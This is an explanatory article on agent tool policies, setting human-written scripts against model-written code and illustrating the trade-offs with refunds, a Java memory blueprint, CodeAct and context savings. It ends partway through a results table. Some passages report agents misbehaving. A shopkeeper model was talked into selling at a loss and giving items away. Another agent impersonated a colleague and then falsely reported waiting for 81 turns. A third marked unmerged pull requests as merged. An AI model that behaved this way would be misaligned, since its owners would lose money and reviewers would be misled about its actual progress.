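# Human-written tool logic and model-written code in language-model agents: reliability, syntax failures and auditability

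## Tool policies and who writes them

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. It cannot look up an order, search a database or pay anyone on its own, so developers give it *tools*, which are functions outside the model that it can have run. The developer's software sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model outputs a short piece of text, in an agreed format, that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The software reads that text, runs the function and sends back the result. The model then either requests another tool or writes its final answer. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers who use the company's models, describes this loop in five steps and gives refunds for lost orders as an example of a tool. A model that works in such a loop, often for many rounds,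 is called an agent.

When a task needs more than one tool, a *tool policy* determines which tool runs next and with what arguments. The term comes from robotics, where a policy turns what a machine observes into what it does next. Much of a tool policy is *control flow*, the order, branches and loops that determine which step runs when. In a *handcrafted policy*, people write the control flow before the run. If the model writes it as a program, usually a new one for each task, it is a *code policy*. Working products usually use neither. Instead, the model writes one *structured tool call*, a request in JSON (a plain-text format of named fields), sees the result, and then picks the next call. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard way to deploy a model with tools.

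### One refund, three ways

Suppose a customer of an online shop fills in the contact form for order A-1042 and writes that her lamp arrived smashed and she would like her money back. Four of the shop's tools matter here. `get_order` looks up the order, `check_eligibility` applies the shop's refund rules, `issue_refund` makes the payment, and `send_email` writes to the customer. A handcrafted policy might look like this in the programming language Python:

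```python
def handle(message, order_id):
    kind = classify(message, ["refund", "delivery", "other"])
    if kind != "refund":
        return pass_to_staff(message)
    order = get_order(order_id)
    check = check_eligibility(order_id)
    if check["eligible"]:
        issue_refund(order_id, order["amount"])
        send_email(order["email"], "refund_sent")
    else:
        send_email(order["email"], "refund_refused")
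```

Only the `classify` line involves the model, which reads the message and returns one of three labels. If it picks the wrong label, a refund request could go to a staff member, or a complaint about a late parcel could go through the refund branch. But no wording in the message can make this script pay before it has checked eligibility. *Building effective agents*, a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls this pattern routing and includes refund requests among its examples. The script is also rigid. If the customer had ordered two lamps and only one had broken, it would refund both, because nobody wrote a branch for refunding part of an order.

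With structured tool calls, nobody has to write the steps down beforehand. The model gets the message, the order number and the descriptions of the four tools, and in the course of the exchange it writes these requests, here slightly simplified:

```json
{"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "A-1042"}}
{"name": "check_eligibility", "arguments": {"order_id": "A-1042"}}
{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 38.50}}
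{"name": "send_email", "arguments": {"to": "kim@example.com", "template": "refund_sent"}}
```

The software runs each request and returns the result before the model writes the next. The model runs five times, once per request and once for its closing reply, or four times if it requests the lookup and the eligibility check together, as OpenAI's interface allows. It copied the figure 38.50 from the result of `get_order`. If only one of two lamps were broken, it could refund half. It could also skip the eligibility check, since nothing in the JSON format imposes an order on the calls. A shop that wants to guarantee that the check runs has to build it into the tools, for instance by having `issue_refund` run it. OpenAI similarly recommends merging functions that always run in sequence and, if the software already knows the order number, passing it to the refund function in code instead of having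 the model supply it. Each of these changes moves some of the control flow from the model to code written by people.

A code policy handles the same message with one program, which the model writes on the spot:

```python
order = get_order(order_id="A-1042")
check = check_eligibility(order_id="A-1042")
if check["eligible"]:
    issue_refund(order_id="A-1042", amount=order["amount"])
    send_email(to=order["email"], template="refund_sent")
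    print("Refunded", order["amount"])
else:
    send_email(to=order["email"], template="refund_refused")
    print("Refused:", check["reason"])
```

The model now runs twice, once to write the program and once to read the printed line and reply. The program passes the amount from one variable to another, so the model doesn't have to copy it. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the documentation for a commercial version, explains that the program runs until it reaches a tool, pauses while the developer's software supplies the result, and then continues. Only the final output goes back to the model. Other developers call this "code mode".

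This program looks almost identical to the shop's own script, with the same tools in the same order and the same branch on eligibility. But the model has just written it, and nobody has read it. The model will write a new program for the next customer's request, and that one might not include the eligibility branch.

### MCP, stubs and sandboxes

Some of the shop's tools may belong to other companies, such as a payment firm or a mail service. Connecting agents to outside services used to take custom code for each pairing of agent and service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024, replaces this with a common interface. A service runs an MCP server, a program that offers tools. The agent's software sends the server a `tools/list` request to get the available tools and their arguments, and a `tools/call` request to run one. According to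 the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the standard covers only this exchange and leaves it to each application how to use its model. Any of the three refunds could therefore use the same server.

A program can only call `check_eligibility` if a function of that name exists where the program runs. A *stub* fills that place. It is a short function that stands for the tool and passes the call on:

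```python
def check_eligibility(order_id: str) -> dict:
    """Returns {"eligible": true or false, "reason": text}."""
    return call_tool("check_eligibility", {"order_id": order_id})
```

The model needs the line in quotation marks because it has to write `check["eligible"]` before it has seen any result, and without that line it would have to guess the name. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) gave three freely downloadable models 119 tasks in a mock company with 42 tools, then repeated the code-writing runs with the descriptions of return values removed from the stubs. Success fell from 89.1% to 66.4% for Gemma-4-26B and from 55.5% to 16.0% for Nemotron-3-Nano, while Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed (99.2% to 97.5%). With ordinary JSON calls, Gemma had reached 86.6% and Nemotron 36.1%, so for both models code did better than JSON with the descriptions and much worse without them. Rai wrote the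 descriptions by hand, so the experiment supports giving the model this information but does not test any automatic way of producing it. The model-written code in this comparison therefore also relied on careful human writing.

Since nobody has read the program before it runs, developers run it in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach. Some sandboxes isolate code more strongly than others. Anthropic uses a container, which is a sealed-off miniature system. Rai used an ordinary process with resource caps and notes that it was not a container. In a post on combining generated code with MCP, Anthropic says that running generated code also requires resource limits and monitoring, and acknowledges that direct tool calls avoid this overhead.

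A tool call from inside a generated program usually still reaches the tool as JSON. In Anthropic's system, the developer's software receives the same kind of JSON block whether the model or a program requested the tool, and one field records which. Comparisons of JSON with code are therefore about what the model has to write, since the tool may receive the same thing in both cases.

### Origins

Researchers were writing the code that connected models and tools by hand before language models began to write it in 2022 and early 2023, in robotics, arithmetic and visual question answering. In *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a model turned instructions for a robot into Python that called perception and movement functions. Told to keep nudging a red block rightwards while it lay to the left of a blue bowl, the model wrote a `while` loop that checked the block's position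 before every nudge. As an early safeguard, the team rejected any program that contained import statements or certain commands that execute further code. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) used the Python interpreter as its only tool, to do arithmetic. The prompt included a few worked examples, such as a word problem about a man who has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, with its solution written as `tennis_balls = 5`, `bought_balls = 2 * 3` and a line that adds the two. The model then wrote similar programs for new problems, and the interpreter ran them. This solved 72.0% of a standard set of school problems, compared with 65.6% when the same model did its sums in prose, and the gap grew to about 40 points when the team put large numbers into the questions. *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) answered questions about pictures. Asked how many muffins each child could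 fairly have, the model wrote a program that found the muffins and the children and divided eight by two. It was given only the names, arguments and descriptions of the vision tools, much as a model with stubs is today. Surís and colleagues contrasted this with hand-designed pipelines, in which researchers had specified in advance how several pretrained models fit together.

### Who fixes the order, and what a call looks like

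Two things vary across the three refunds, and arguments about agents often run them together. One is who fixes the control flow. Anthropic draws its line between "workflows" and "agents" here: in a workflow the models and tools follow code paths that someone laid down beforehand, and in an agent the model directs its own process. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, illustrate the difference with a small job, to fetch eight web pages, summarise each and write a report. Either the model works out at every turn which page comes next and when to stop, or a three-line loop goes through the pages and calls the model only for the summaries. The other thing that varies is the format in which the model writes a call, JSON or code. All the combinations exist:

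| | The model writes JSON | The model writes code |
|---|---|---|
| **People fix the control flow** | A script stops at a set step and has the model fill in the arguments of one named tool | A script stops at a set step and has the model write a short program for that step alone |
| **The model fixes the control flow** | The refund as a series of structured tool calls | The refund as one model-written program |

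The shop's own script belongs in the top row but in neither column, because the model writes only a label, not a tool call. OpenAI's interface supports the top-left cell directly, through a setting that forces the model to call one particular function. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) recommends the top-right combination. Its Source Code Agent runs a human-written program, inside which a model may still write code for an open-ended step. CodeAct, the design in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), belongs in the bottom-right cell, although its model writes a snippet, receives the result and then writes another, whereas the refund program runs in one go.

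A finding that models do better writing code than JSON does not support writing the shop's script, even though the script and the model's program are both Python code. Patel and colleagues gave each model the same task and functions and changed only how it expressed and executed the calls. The model picked the calls in both arms, and they did not test a fixed procedure. Likewise, if a human-written loop gets through the eight web pages more reliably than a model in charge of its own steps, that favours the loop but doesn't show whether the model would have done better or worse by writing Python instead of JSON.

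The two axes are not fully independent, however. A model that writes JSON calls chooses each step after seeing the last result, whereas a model that writes a whole program chooses the branches beforehand and the interpreter follows them exactly. Switching from JSON to code can therefore change when the model makes its choices as well as how it writes them down. The comparison by Patel and colleagues mostly leaves this effect out, because their stubs contacted no real service and only returned the arguments they received. In the refund example, they tested whether a model writes `check_eligibility(order_id="A-1042")` correctly, but not what its program does when the order is ineligible.

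The format may hardly matter for a job as short as this refund. Anthropic tested its code-based calling on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and telecom companies in which each turn makes one or two calls in sequence. Scores stayed the same and the cost rose by roughly 8%. Who sets the order of the steps matters more, because a shop that pays before checking eligibility may pay money it did not owe. Even so, an Anthropic post that uses refund requests to illustrate a fixed workflow also lists customer support, including refunds, among the jobs that suit an agent.

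## The case for tool logic written by people

Many of the jobs that companies give to agents follow a known order of steps. A clerk at the lamp shop looks up the order, applies the refund rules and only then pays. People who favour handcrafted policies see no point in having a model work out these steps afresh for every customer. Qi and colleagues go furthest, separating the parts of a workflow that must run exactly as written, such as loops and branches, from the parts that need interpretation, such as summarising a page. Programming languages already execute loops and branches exactly. A language model draws each piece of text from a probability distribution, so whenever it picks the next step, it may pick the wrong one. In their example of the eight web pages, it may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. Qi and colleagues accept that a better model will make fewer mistakes,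 but argue that only a written loop guarantees eight passes.

Another reason to use code is to enforce rules. A developer can tell a model in its prompt to check eligibility before paying, but the model has to follow the instruction every time, and customers can argue with it. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a modified Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office, and employees goaded it into selling goods at a substantial loss. Anthropic reports that they talked it into giving them discount codes over Slack, and that it gave away some items, including a tungsten cube. The lamp shop's refund script doesn't have this weakness if code computes `check["eligible"]`. If a model judged eligibility from the customer's message, a persuasive customer could still get past the `if` statement.

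Anthropic's shop did better in its second phase. According to The Decoder, the key change was making the model follow procedures, which required it to research and calculate prices instead of guessing them. The developers also gave it a customer database, a list of purchase prices and a web browser, so the improvement can't be attributed to the procedures alone.

A script also needs only one review. A colleague can read the refund script's eleven lines in a few minutes, and what she learns about the order of the steps applies to every refund until someone edits the file. With a code policy, someone would have to read a program for every customer. Fixing the steps seems to improve auditability more reliably than accuracy. In *One Step at a Time* (2026), it made every model's work easier to audit but raised accuracy only for a lightweight model.

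Finally, engineers can trace a failure in a script to a particular call and inspect what it returned. Qi and colleagues contrast this with searching for one bad turn in a fifty-step transcript. That search can be hard. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The typical fault occurred 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap between a fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for an answer. Wang, Wen and colleagues did not study fixed workflows for comparison. A wrong value can also travel far through a script, but it can only have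 come from a few known places.

### The Source Code Agent

Qiu and colleagues at Alibaba designed their Source Code Agent around these arguments. An expert writes the procedure as ordinary source code, called an Execution Blueprint. The expert can start from a template, or have a model draft the code from a plain description and then correct the draft. A deterministic engine, which always takes the same path given the same values, runs the blueprint in a sandbox. At points the expert has chosen, the blueprint calls the model with a narrow task and a required output format, for example to identify the three object types that use the most memory and return them as JSON. Ordinary code checks the format of the answer, and the engine goes on to the next line. The model can reason freely within its task, but it does not choose the next step.

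Their main example is a Java program that runs out of memory. Java keeps a program's data in an area called the heap, and objects that have been around for a while collect in a part of it called the old generation. If this part fills up, the program can crash. An experienced engineer measures it with a tool called `jstat`. If it is nearly full, she saves a copy of the heap with another tool, `jmap`, and looks for whatever is taking up the space. Put together from their examples and much simplified, the blueprint looks like this:

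```python
host = find_host(alert)
if old_generation_usage(host) > 0.9:      # jstat reports this figure
    if serves_customers(host):
        stop("Take this machine out of service first")
    dump = save_heap(host)                # jmap writes this file
    evidence = combine(read_dump(dump), search_logs(host))
    cause = ask_model("Explain the likely cause", evidence)
    remedy = ask_model("Suggest a remedy", cause)
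    open_draft_ticket(cause, remedy)
```

The model appears only in the two `ask_model` lines. Everything else, including the 90% threshold, comes from the expert. Qiu and colleagues report that the full 332-line version handles about 40 groups of such errors a week. In one incident it found an overgrown cache of user sessions, and the model traced this to an expiry setting that had dropped to zero after a database change. The draft ticket was ready in about five minutes, compared with an average of about thirty for engineers working by hand. The engineer on duty read it for 75 seconds and accepted it.

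The check on `serves_customers` matters most to their argument. `jmap` freezes the program while it copies the heap, so customers have to wait if the machine is still serving them. Before the team added this check, about six incidents a quarter involved a heap copy from a machine in use, and afterwards there were none. These figures come from operations, not a controlled experiment, and Qiu and colleagues do not separate earlier mistakes made by agents from those made by engineers following a manual checklist. But the mechanism is clear, since the engine cannot reach the `save_heap` line while the machine is in service.

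They illustrate the same contrast with travel planning. A model prompted not to send a traveller to the same restaurant twice may still do so, but a blueprint can keep a list of the restaurants used and raise an error if one is repeated. On the benchmark behind this example, the Source Code Agent produced about twice as many passing plans as the best competing system.

This is a strong argument for putting rules in code, but a rule can also sit inside a tool, as the shop's eligibility check does. In *Build agents, not pipelines*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke addresses the worry that an agent with an email tool might send too many messages or write to the wrong people. He suggests building the tool so that it can only write to the right address and, if necessary, only once. Alibaba could likewise put the check on customers inside the `save_heap` tool, so that no agent could bypass it,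 whoever chose the order of the steps. A tool can block a call made at the wrong moment but can't make an agent call it, so a blueprint has a clearer advantage with requirements that no single tool can enforce, such as searching the logs in every diagnosis.

Qiu and colleagues also argue that model-written code does not meet their needs, because CodeAct improves how a model expresses an action but still lets the model choose which action to take at every turn. A program that calls `save_heap(host)` can be valid Python and still freeze a machine that customers are using.

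### How errors compound

Leaving fewer decisions to the model should also reduce mistakes. If a model makes each decision correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, it makes *n* decisions without a mistake with probability *p*ⁿ. At 98% accuracy, the chance of getting ten decisions right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. If a script takes over eight of them and leaves two to the model, as in the Java blueprint, the chance rises to 0.98², or about 96%. The share of jobs with a mistake therefore falls from about 18% to 4%.

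| Accuracy per decision | 2 decisions | 10 decisions | 50 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 98% | 96% | 82% | 36% |
| 99% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% | 95% |

The benefit of the script therefore depends on the model's accuracy. Going from ten decisions to two adds 14 percentage points at 98% accuracy and less than one point at 99.9%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula to calculate how many steps a model can take before its chance of a flawless run falls to one half. The number is ln 0.5 / ln *p*, or about 34 steps at 98%, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. They conclude that small improvements in a model can make much longer tasks possible. Qi and colleagues conclude from the same compounding that a model in charge of its own steps will always fail if the task is long enough. Both conclusions follow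 from the formula, and which one matters to a company depends on the length of its tasks.

The calculation also treats all ten decisions as equally hard, which favours the script. Scripts usually take over the easy decisions, such as which page to fetch next, and leave the hard ones to the model. Suppose the model gets the eight easy decisions right 99.9% of the time and the two hard ones 90% of the time. On its own, the model would then finish about 80% of jobs without a mistake, compared with 81% with the script.

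Independence is the weakest assumption, and it can fail in either direction. A model that has made a mistake may be more likely to make another. To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached. In every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. They then replaced the earlier turns with made-up ones in which a chosen share of the totals were wrong. The more wrong totals a model saw, the less accurate it was at turn 100, and larger models were no less susceptible. *p*ⁿ therefore overestimates the reliability of models that show this effect. Models that reason before they answer did not show it, so this part of the case for scripts has weakened as reasoning models have become common.

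The formula counts a job as lost at the first wrong decision, but an agent can recover, for example by trying something else when a tool returns an error message. Wang, Wen and colleagues illustrate how much recovery could matter with a small model that uses invented numbers. At each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if the agent never corrects an error, and about 60% do if it has a 25% chance of correcting one at each step. In 72% of the failed runs they studied, though, something had contradicted the error before the end, and in 88% of those no agent acted on the contradiction.

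Correct decisions can also cluster. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) built a simple simulated agent from the earlier cases in a multinational company's purchasing records, which covered 251,734 cases. The agent was a table of frequencies, not a language model. It chose the step that had most often come next in the past and passed unclear or risky steps to a person. At one setting, multiplying the probabilities together predicted that 40.4% of the later cases would finish without an error by the agent, but 49.6% did. A purchase that starts on the routine path tends to stay on it, so the agent gets many steps right in the same cases. In the extreme, if all of a model's mistakes fell on the same 2% of jobs, it would finish 98% of jobs correctly however many decisions each one took.

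Real comparisons are hard to fit to the formula. *Less Is More* (2026) tested chatbot designs for static analysis (examining program code without running it). With Qwen 72B, an agent that called tools averaged 4.8 steps and got 25.0% of answers right, compared with 58.3% for a design without an agent loop. By the formula, 4.8 steps at 90% accuracy each would give about 60%, and a result of 25% would require about 75% accuracy per step. The paper presents compounding as a hypothesis that fits the results but that the experiment did not isolate. It also describes more specific failures, such as agents that kept calling tools to gather context and never settled on an answer.

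### A script at Imprint

In *Building an internal agent*, Will Larson describes an example from Imprint, the credit card company where he works. Engineers there post their pull requests in a Slack channel. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague reviews before it is merged into the main version. People often forgot to mark a post once the change had been merged, so others wasted time opening it. Larson gave a model tools for Slack and for GitHub, the site that hosts the code, and wrote a prompt telling it to read the last ten messages, find the links to pull requests, look up the status of each, and add a "merged" mark to the posts whose requests had been merged or closed.

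This mostly worked, but the model sometimes marked pull requests that nobody had merged. Colleagues then ignored those requests, which still needed a review. The automation had made the marks less useful than before, because a wrong mark could leave a colleague's work waiting, while a missing one had only meant an extra click.

Larson's team then added a setting that lets a Python script coordinate the job in place of the model. The script has the same tools and can call a model, but only for particular judgements. Engineers check these scripts into the company's codebase and review them like any other code. In *Building internal agents*, the digest of his series from January 2026, Larson writes that such workflows "have always worked well for us". He gives no error rates for either version. The job also suits a script unusually well, since finding a link and reading a status field need hardly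 any judgement.

Imprint still starts every workflow with a model in charge, and the team rewrites it as a script only if the model proves too unreliable or too slow. A coding agent can almost always turn the prompt into a script in one attempt. Since a model often writes the first draft, these scripts differ from a code policy in that people review and keep them. Larson says the team still has no good method for workflows that nobody understands well yet.

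*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined 20 deployed or nearly deployed systems closely and found that 16 of them also used predefined workflows, with the main steps fixed in advance. One of them, which prepares insurance approvals for clinicians, always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and the agent chooses how to proceed only within each task. In the accompanying survey, 68% of deployed agents took fewer than ten steps before a person intervened. The teams said they wanted control and human oversight. These findings show what companies trusted in 2025, when the best models they used included Claude Opus 4.1 and o3. Much stronger models have appeared since. Goedecke knew of several projects that had replaced a fixed flow with an agent, but of none that had replaced an agent with a fixed flow, as Imprint did.

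### Objections and replies

Goedecke's main objection is that a fixed flow has to collect everything the model will need before the model has looked at the problem. An agent fixing a program can open another file if it turns out to need one. Whoever writes a fixed flow has to predict which files will matter, and Goedecke thinks this is often as hard as solving the problem. He points out that the most successful coding products are agents.

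Qi and colleagues don't dispute this for exploratory work. They claim only that people should write down a structure they already know. For tasks such as looking for security flaws, they also allow a combination in which code sets the maximum number of steps and the stopping conditions, and the model chooses what to do within those limits.

A well-built script can stop when it reaches a case that nobody planned for. Qiu and colleagues describe a second system, for crashes in an Android app, in which one type of crash has no procedure yet. The engine reports that it has found no handler instead of letting a model guess. This is safe, but a person then has to do the work. A missing rule is more dangerous than a missing procedure, because the run continues. In the travel-planning test, the Source Code Agent broke users' stated requirements, such as a budget, 336 times, compared with 265 for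 the strongest rival. Qiu and colleagues write that explicit checks for these requirements would close the gap.

Another drawback is that somebody has to write the script and update it whenever the business changes. Goedecke adds that an agent gains more from each new model because it leaves more to the model. Qiu and colleagues reply that their blueprint for leave requests is only 87 lines long, and that of 53 workflows people wrote with a model's help, more than 90% passed their tests and a review within five rounds of dialogue. The difficult remainder included business rules that contradicted each other, which the rules' owner had to resolve before anyone could write them as code. These figures cover writing the first version and don't measure long-term maintenance.

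Tool logic written by people is easier to maintain when the rules it depends on change on a schedule. In *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built a system that assigns customs codes to goods by working down through the tariff's existing chapters, headings and subheadings in six fixed stages. China usually revises its tariff once a year, and the team then re-indexes only the chapters and headings that have changed. Agents need maintenance too. *Measuring Agents in Production* found that a new model can break an existing system, and that some teams keep an old model running for this reason. But this happens because prompts and tests come to depend on one model's behaviour, so a script that calls a model can break in the same way.

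People also write bugs, and a script repeats them on every run. The shop's script would overpay every customer who received one broken lamp out of two, a mistake that a model might have noticed. But an engineer can reproduce such a bug at will and fix it for all later runs with one edit. Qi and colleagues point out that a test can replace the model's reply with a fixed one and then check what the surrounding code does. These advantages help only once somebody has noticed the mistake or thought to test for it. With payments, a bug that nobody notices for a month could cost more than a model's occasional errors.

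Even a perfect script does not make the model's own answers consistent. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) explains that the same request can produce different outputs even under settings meant to prevent this, partly because a provider's computers process requests in changing batches. The paper also summarises an experiment by Dhage in which a fixed set of states, forced tool choices and checks on the output had mixed effects on whether repeated runs matched. Most setups became fully repeatable only after Dhage also had code check the model's plan before any tool ran.

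The customs system shows how much the results of a fixed flow can still depend on the model. Every product goes through the same stages in the same order, but when Zhang and colleagues swapped one model for a smaller one, the two versions chose the same six-digit code for only 77.4% of products. With the larger model, the first choice matched the benchmark's answer 64.2% of the time, although the team's own review suggests that some of the benchmark's answers are wrong.

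Mandl and colleagues accept such variation as long as it cannot enter the company's records unchecked. Before a run, people decide which properties of the result matter and what conditions it must meet, and a fixed check at the end accepts or rejects the result. Two versions of a program may look quite different and both pass, because they behave the same way and add no new security problems. Such a check is hard to find for a customs code. Code can confirm that a number exists in the tariff, but it may take a customs officer to decide whether it is the right one for a particular phone case.

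## The case for letting the model write the code

The lamp shop can write a script for refunds because it pays refunds every day. Other jobs come up only once. Suppose the supplier admits that a batch of lamps left the factory with cracked bases, and the manager asks which of last month's 400 orders contained one and have had no refund yet. With structured tool calls, the model would have to request 400 orders and read them all. If it can write code, four lines are enough:

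```python
for order_id in list_orders(month="2026-11"):
    order = get_order(order_id)
    if order["batch"] == "7714" and not order["refunded"]:
        print(order_id, order["email"])
```

JSON has no loops, branches or variables. Wang and colleagues, who designed CodeAct, point out that a developer who wants a branch has to engineer it, for instance by building a tool that imitates an `if` statement. The argument for model-written code also draws on the case for handcrafted policies. Qi and colleagues want loops in code because an interpreter never skips an iteration, which is equally true when a model writes the loop.

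Models have also read far more code than tool calls. In *Code Mode*, a 2025 post for the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, Varda and Pai explain that a model signals a tool call with special markers that never occur in ordinary text. Developers therefore have to train it on made-up examples, whereas the code it has read comes from millions of real projects. Varda and Pai compare this to teaching Shakespeare Mandarin for a month and then asking him to write a play in it. The argument weakens as developers train models on more tool calls, and there were signs of this by 2024.

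Code also lets a model combine operations that nobody planned to combine. Cloudflare's developer interface has over 2,500 operations, too many to offer as separate tools. Carey's later Cloudflare post, also titled *Code Mode*, describes an agent with only two tools. One runs code that searches the list of operations, and the other runs code that uses them. In Carey's example, a user asks for protection against attacks that flood a server with traffic. The agent finds the relevant operations, checks which settings they accept, lists the existing rules and then fetches two sets of rules with one program. This takes four tool calls, and nobody had to build a tool for the request. A model that writes Python can use existing software packages in the same way. Wang and colleagues show one using standard libraries to download a table, fit a statistical model to it and draw charts.

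### The CodeAct loop

An interpreter also gives feedback that nobody has to design. If a program asks for a field that does not exist, Python stops and prints an error message with the name of the field and the line. With JSON calls, somebody has to write such messages or pass them on from the tool's own code. CodeAct uses this feedback in a loop:

1. The model reads the user's request or the output of its last piece of code.
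2. It may write down some reasoning about what to do next.
3. It writes either a message to the user or a piece of Python.
4. If it wrote Python, the interpreter runs it and returns the output, including any error message, and the loop starts again.

The first search for cracked lamps might stop with `KeyError: 'batch'` because this field is named `lot` in the shop's records. The model could then print one order, find the right name and rerun the search with one word changed.

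A program that runs in one go loses part of this advantage, because the model has to write every line before it sees a result. *I-PTC* (2026) avoids this problem by giving the agent something like a notebook, in which variables survive from one piece of code to the next. The agent can run part of a program, look at the output and carry on without fetching the data again. Among commercial systems, Anthropic's lets a developer reuse the same container, while OpenAI's starts each program in a fresh environment that keeps nothing from earlier runs.

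### The 2024 experiment

Wang and colleagues compared Python with JSON and with plain text in a fixed format. They tested 17 models, including Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4, in two experiments designed to separate the effect of a model's familiarity with a format from the benefits of loops and variables.

To measure familiarity, Wang and colleagues used an existing test, API-Bank, and had each model write single calls, so that loops and variables could not help. Most models did about as well in Python as in the other formats, or better. The freely downloadable models were weakest in JSON. Llama-2-13b, for example, got 8.5% of its calls right in JSON and 37–38% in each of the other formats. Commercial models did much better in JSON, and for one version of GPT-4 it was the best format, at 82.7% compared with 76.7% in Python. The researchers suspected that the companies had trained these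 models specifically on JSON. If so, special training can overcome the disadvantage that Varda and Pai describe.

The other experiment let models write complete programs. Wang and colleagues wrote a new benchmark, M³ToolEval, with 82 tasks in areas such as finance, travel planning and web browsing, most of which required several tools. A model had ten turns to find the answer. For 12 of the 17 models, code was the best format or tied for best. The version of GPT-4 that had done better with JSON on single calls solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. This lead of about 20 percentage points over the next best format is the source of the paper's headline figure, "up to 20% higher success rate". With code, the model needed 5.5 turns on average, about two fewer than with the other formats. Since it was worse at writing single calls in Python, the advantage of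 code here probably comes from combining tools, not from greater skill with the language.

JSON did as well as code with three of the models and better with four. The clearest case was Anthropic's claude-instant-1, which solved 31.7% of the tasks with JSON and 20.7% with code. With the other three, JSON led by only one to three tasks. No freely downloadable model solved more than 13 of the 82 tasks in any format, so their results are weak evidence about which format is better. Wang and colleagues also trained two small models on data that included 7,139 recorded runs, favouring runs in which a model corrected its own error. The training raised the Mistral-based model from 0% to 12.2% on the new benchmark, but the one based on Llama 2 stayed at 0%.

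All of these models are far behind today's, but in 2026 Patel and colleagues again found that code's advantage over JSON grew with the number of calls that depended on each other.

### Keeping data out of the context

Companies that sell versions of this idea mostly promise to reduce the amount of text the model has to read. Each time a model runs, it reads its *context*, which contains the instructions, the tool descriptions and everything that has happened so far. Developers pay for this text by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. A context has a maximum length, and models tend to do worse as irrelevant text builds up in it.

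Direct tool calls add every request and result to the context, where they stay. With code mode or programmatic tool calling, the results go to the running program, so the context grows only by the program and whatever it prints. *ProgAgent* (2026) states this difference formally.

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, a post from late 2025, illustrates this with a question about which members of a team have exceeded their travel budget. The team has 20 people, each with 50 to 100 items of expenses. Somewhat simplified, the model writes:

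```python
over = []
for person in get_team_members("engineering"):
    items = get_expenses(person["id"], "Q3")
    spent = sum(item["amount"] for item in items)
    limit = get_budget_by_level(person["level"])["travel_limit"]
    if spent > limit:
        over.append((person["name"], spent, limit))
print(over)
```

The model reads two or three names instead of more than a thousand items, and Python does the adding up.

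The saving can be larger than the data itself, because a model rereads its whole context every time it runs. Suppose the instructions take up 5,000 tokens and the expenses of each of 20 people take up 2,000. If the model requests the expenses one person at a time, it runs 21 times and reads 5,000 tokens, then 7,000, then 9,000, up to 45,000, for a total of 525,000. If it instead writes a 300-token program that prints 100 tokens, it runs twice and reads 10,400. The difference is smaller if the model requests all 20 sets of expenses at once, since it then also runs only twice and reads 50,000 tokens. The difference in price is smaller too, because providers discount text that a model has read before. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price for it with GPT-6 Astra.

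Anthropic's post on combining generated code with MCP gives a more dramatic example. A user asks an agent to fetch the transcript of a sales meeting from Google Drive and attach it to a customer's record in Salesforce. With direct calls, the model reads the transcript and then must write it out again as an argument, which could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. If the model writes a program instead, the program passes the transcript between the tools in a variable. The agent also opens only the tool descriptions it needs, which the developers have stored as files, rather than loading them all at the start. Anthropic puts the total at 2,000 tokens, down from 150,000, a saving of 98.7%. This is one illustrative task, and Anthropic gives no success rates for it.

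Most of that saving probably comes from the tool descriptions, since the transcript accounts for only about a third of the 150,000 tokens. An agent doesn't have to write code to avoid loading them all at the start. In its late 2025 post, Anthropic describes a search tool that finds descriptions when the model needs them. In one setup, this cut the context at the start of a job from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. It also raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1% on tests with large sets of tools. The same caveat applies to Carey's comparison for Cloudflare, in which two code-running tools take up about 1,000 tokens and separate tools for every operation would take up 1.17 million. Carey replies that a search tool needs maintenance, and that every description it finds still takes up space in the context.

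Keeping data out of the context can also protect privacy. A program can copy customers' phone numbers from a spreadsheet into a sales database without the model reading them.

### Measured gains and when to call tools directly

Across whole benchmarks, the savings are closer to a third. Anthropic reports in its current documentation that billed input tokens fell by about 38% on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, with no change in accuracy. It also reports typical savings of 20 to 40% for customers who give the model 10 to 49 tools.

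The largest gains in accuracy come from web search, where most of what an agent retrieves is irrelevant. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) compared two models with and without the ability to write code that filters web pages before they enter the context. BrowseComp asks for one fact that is hard to find, and DeepsearchQA for a complete list of answers:

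| Test and model | Without filtering code | With filtering code |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 46.6% |
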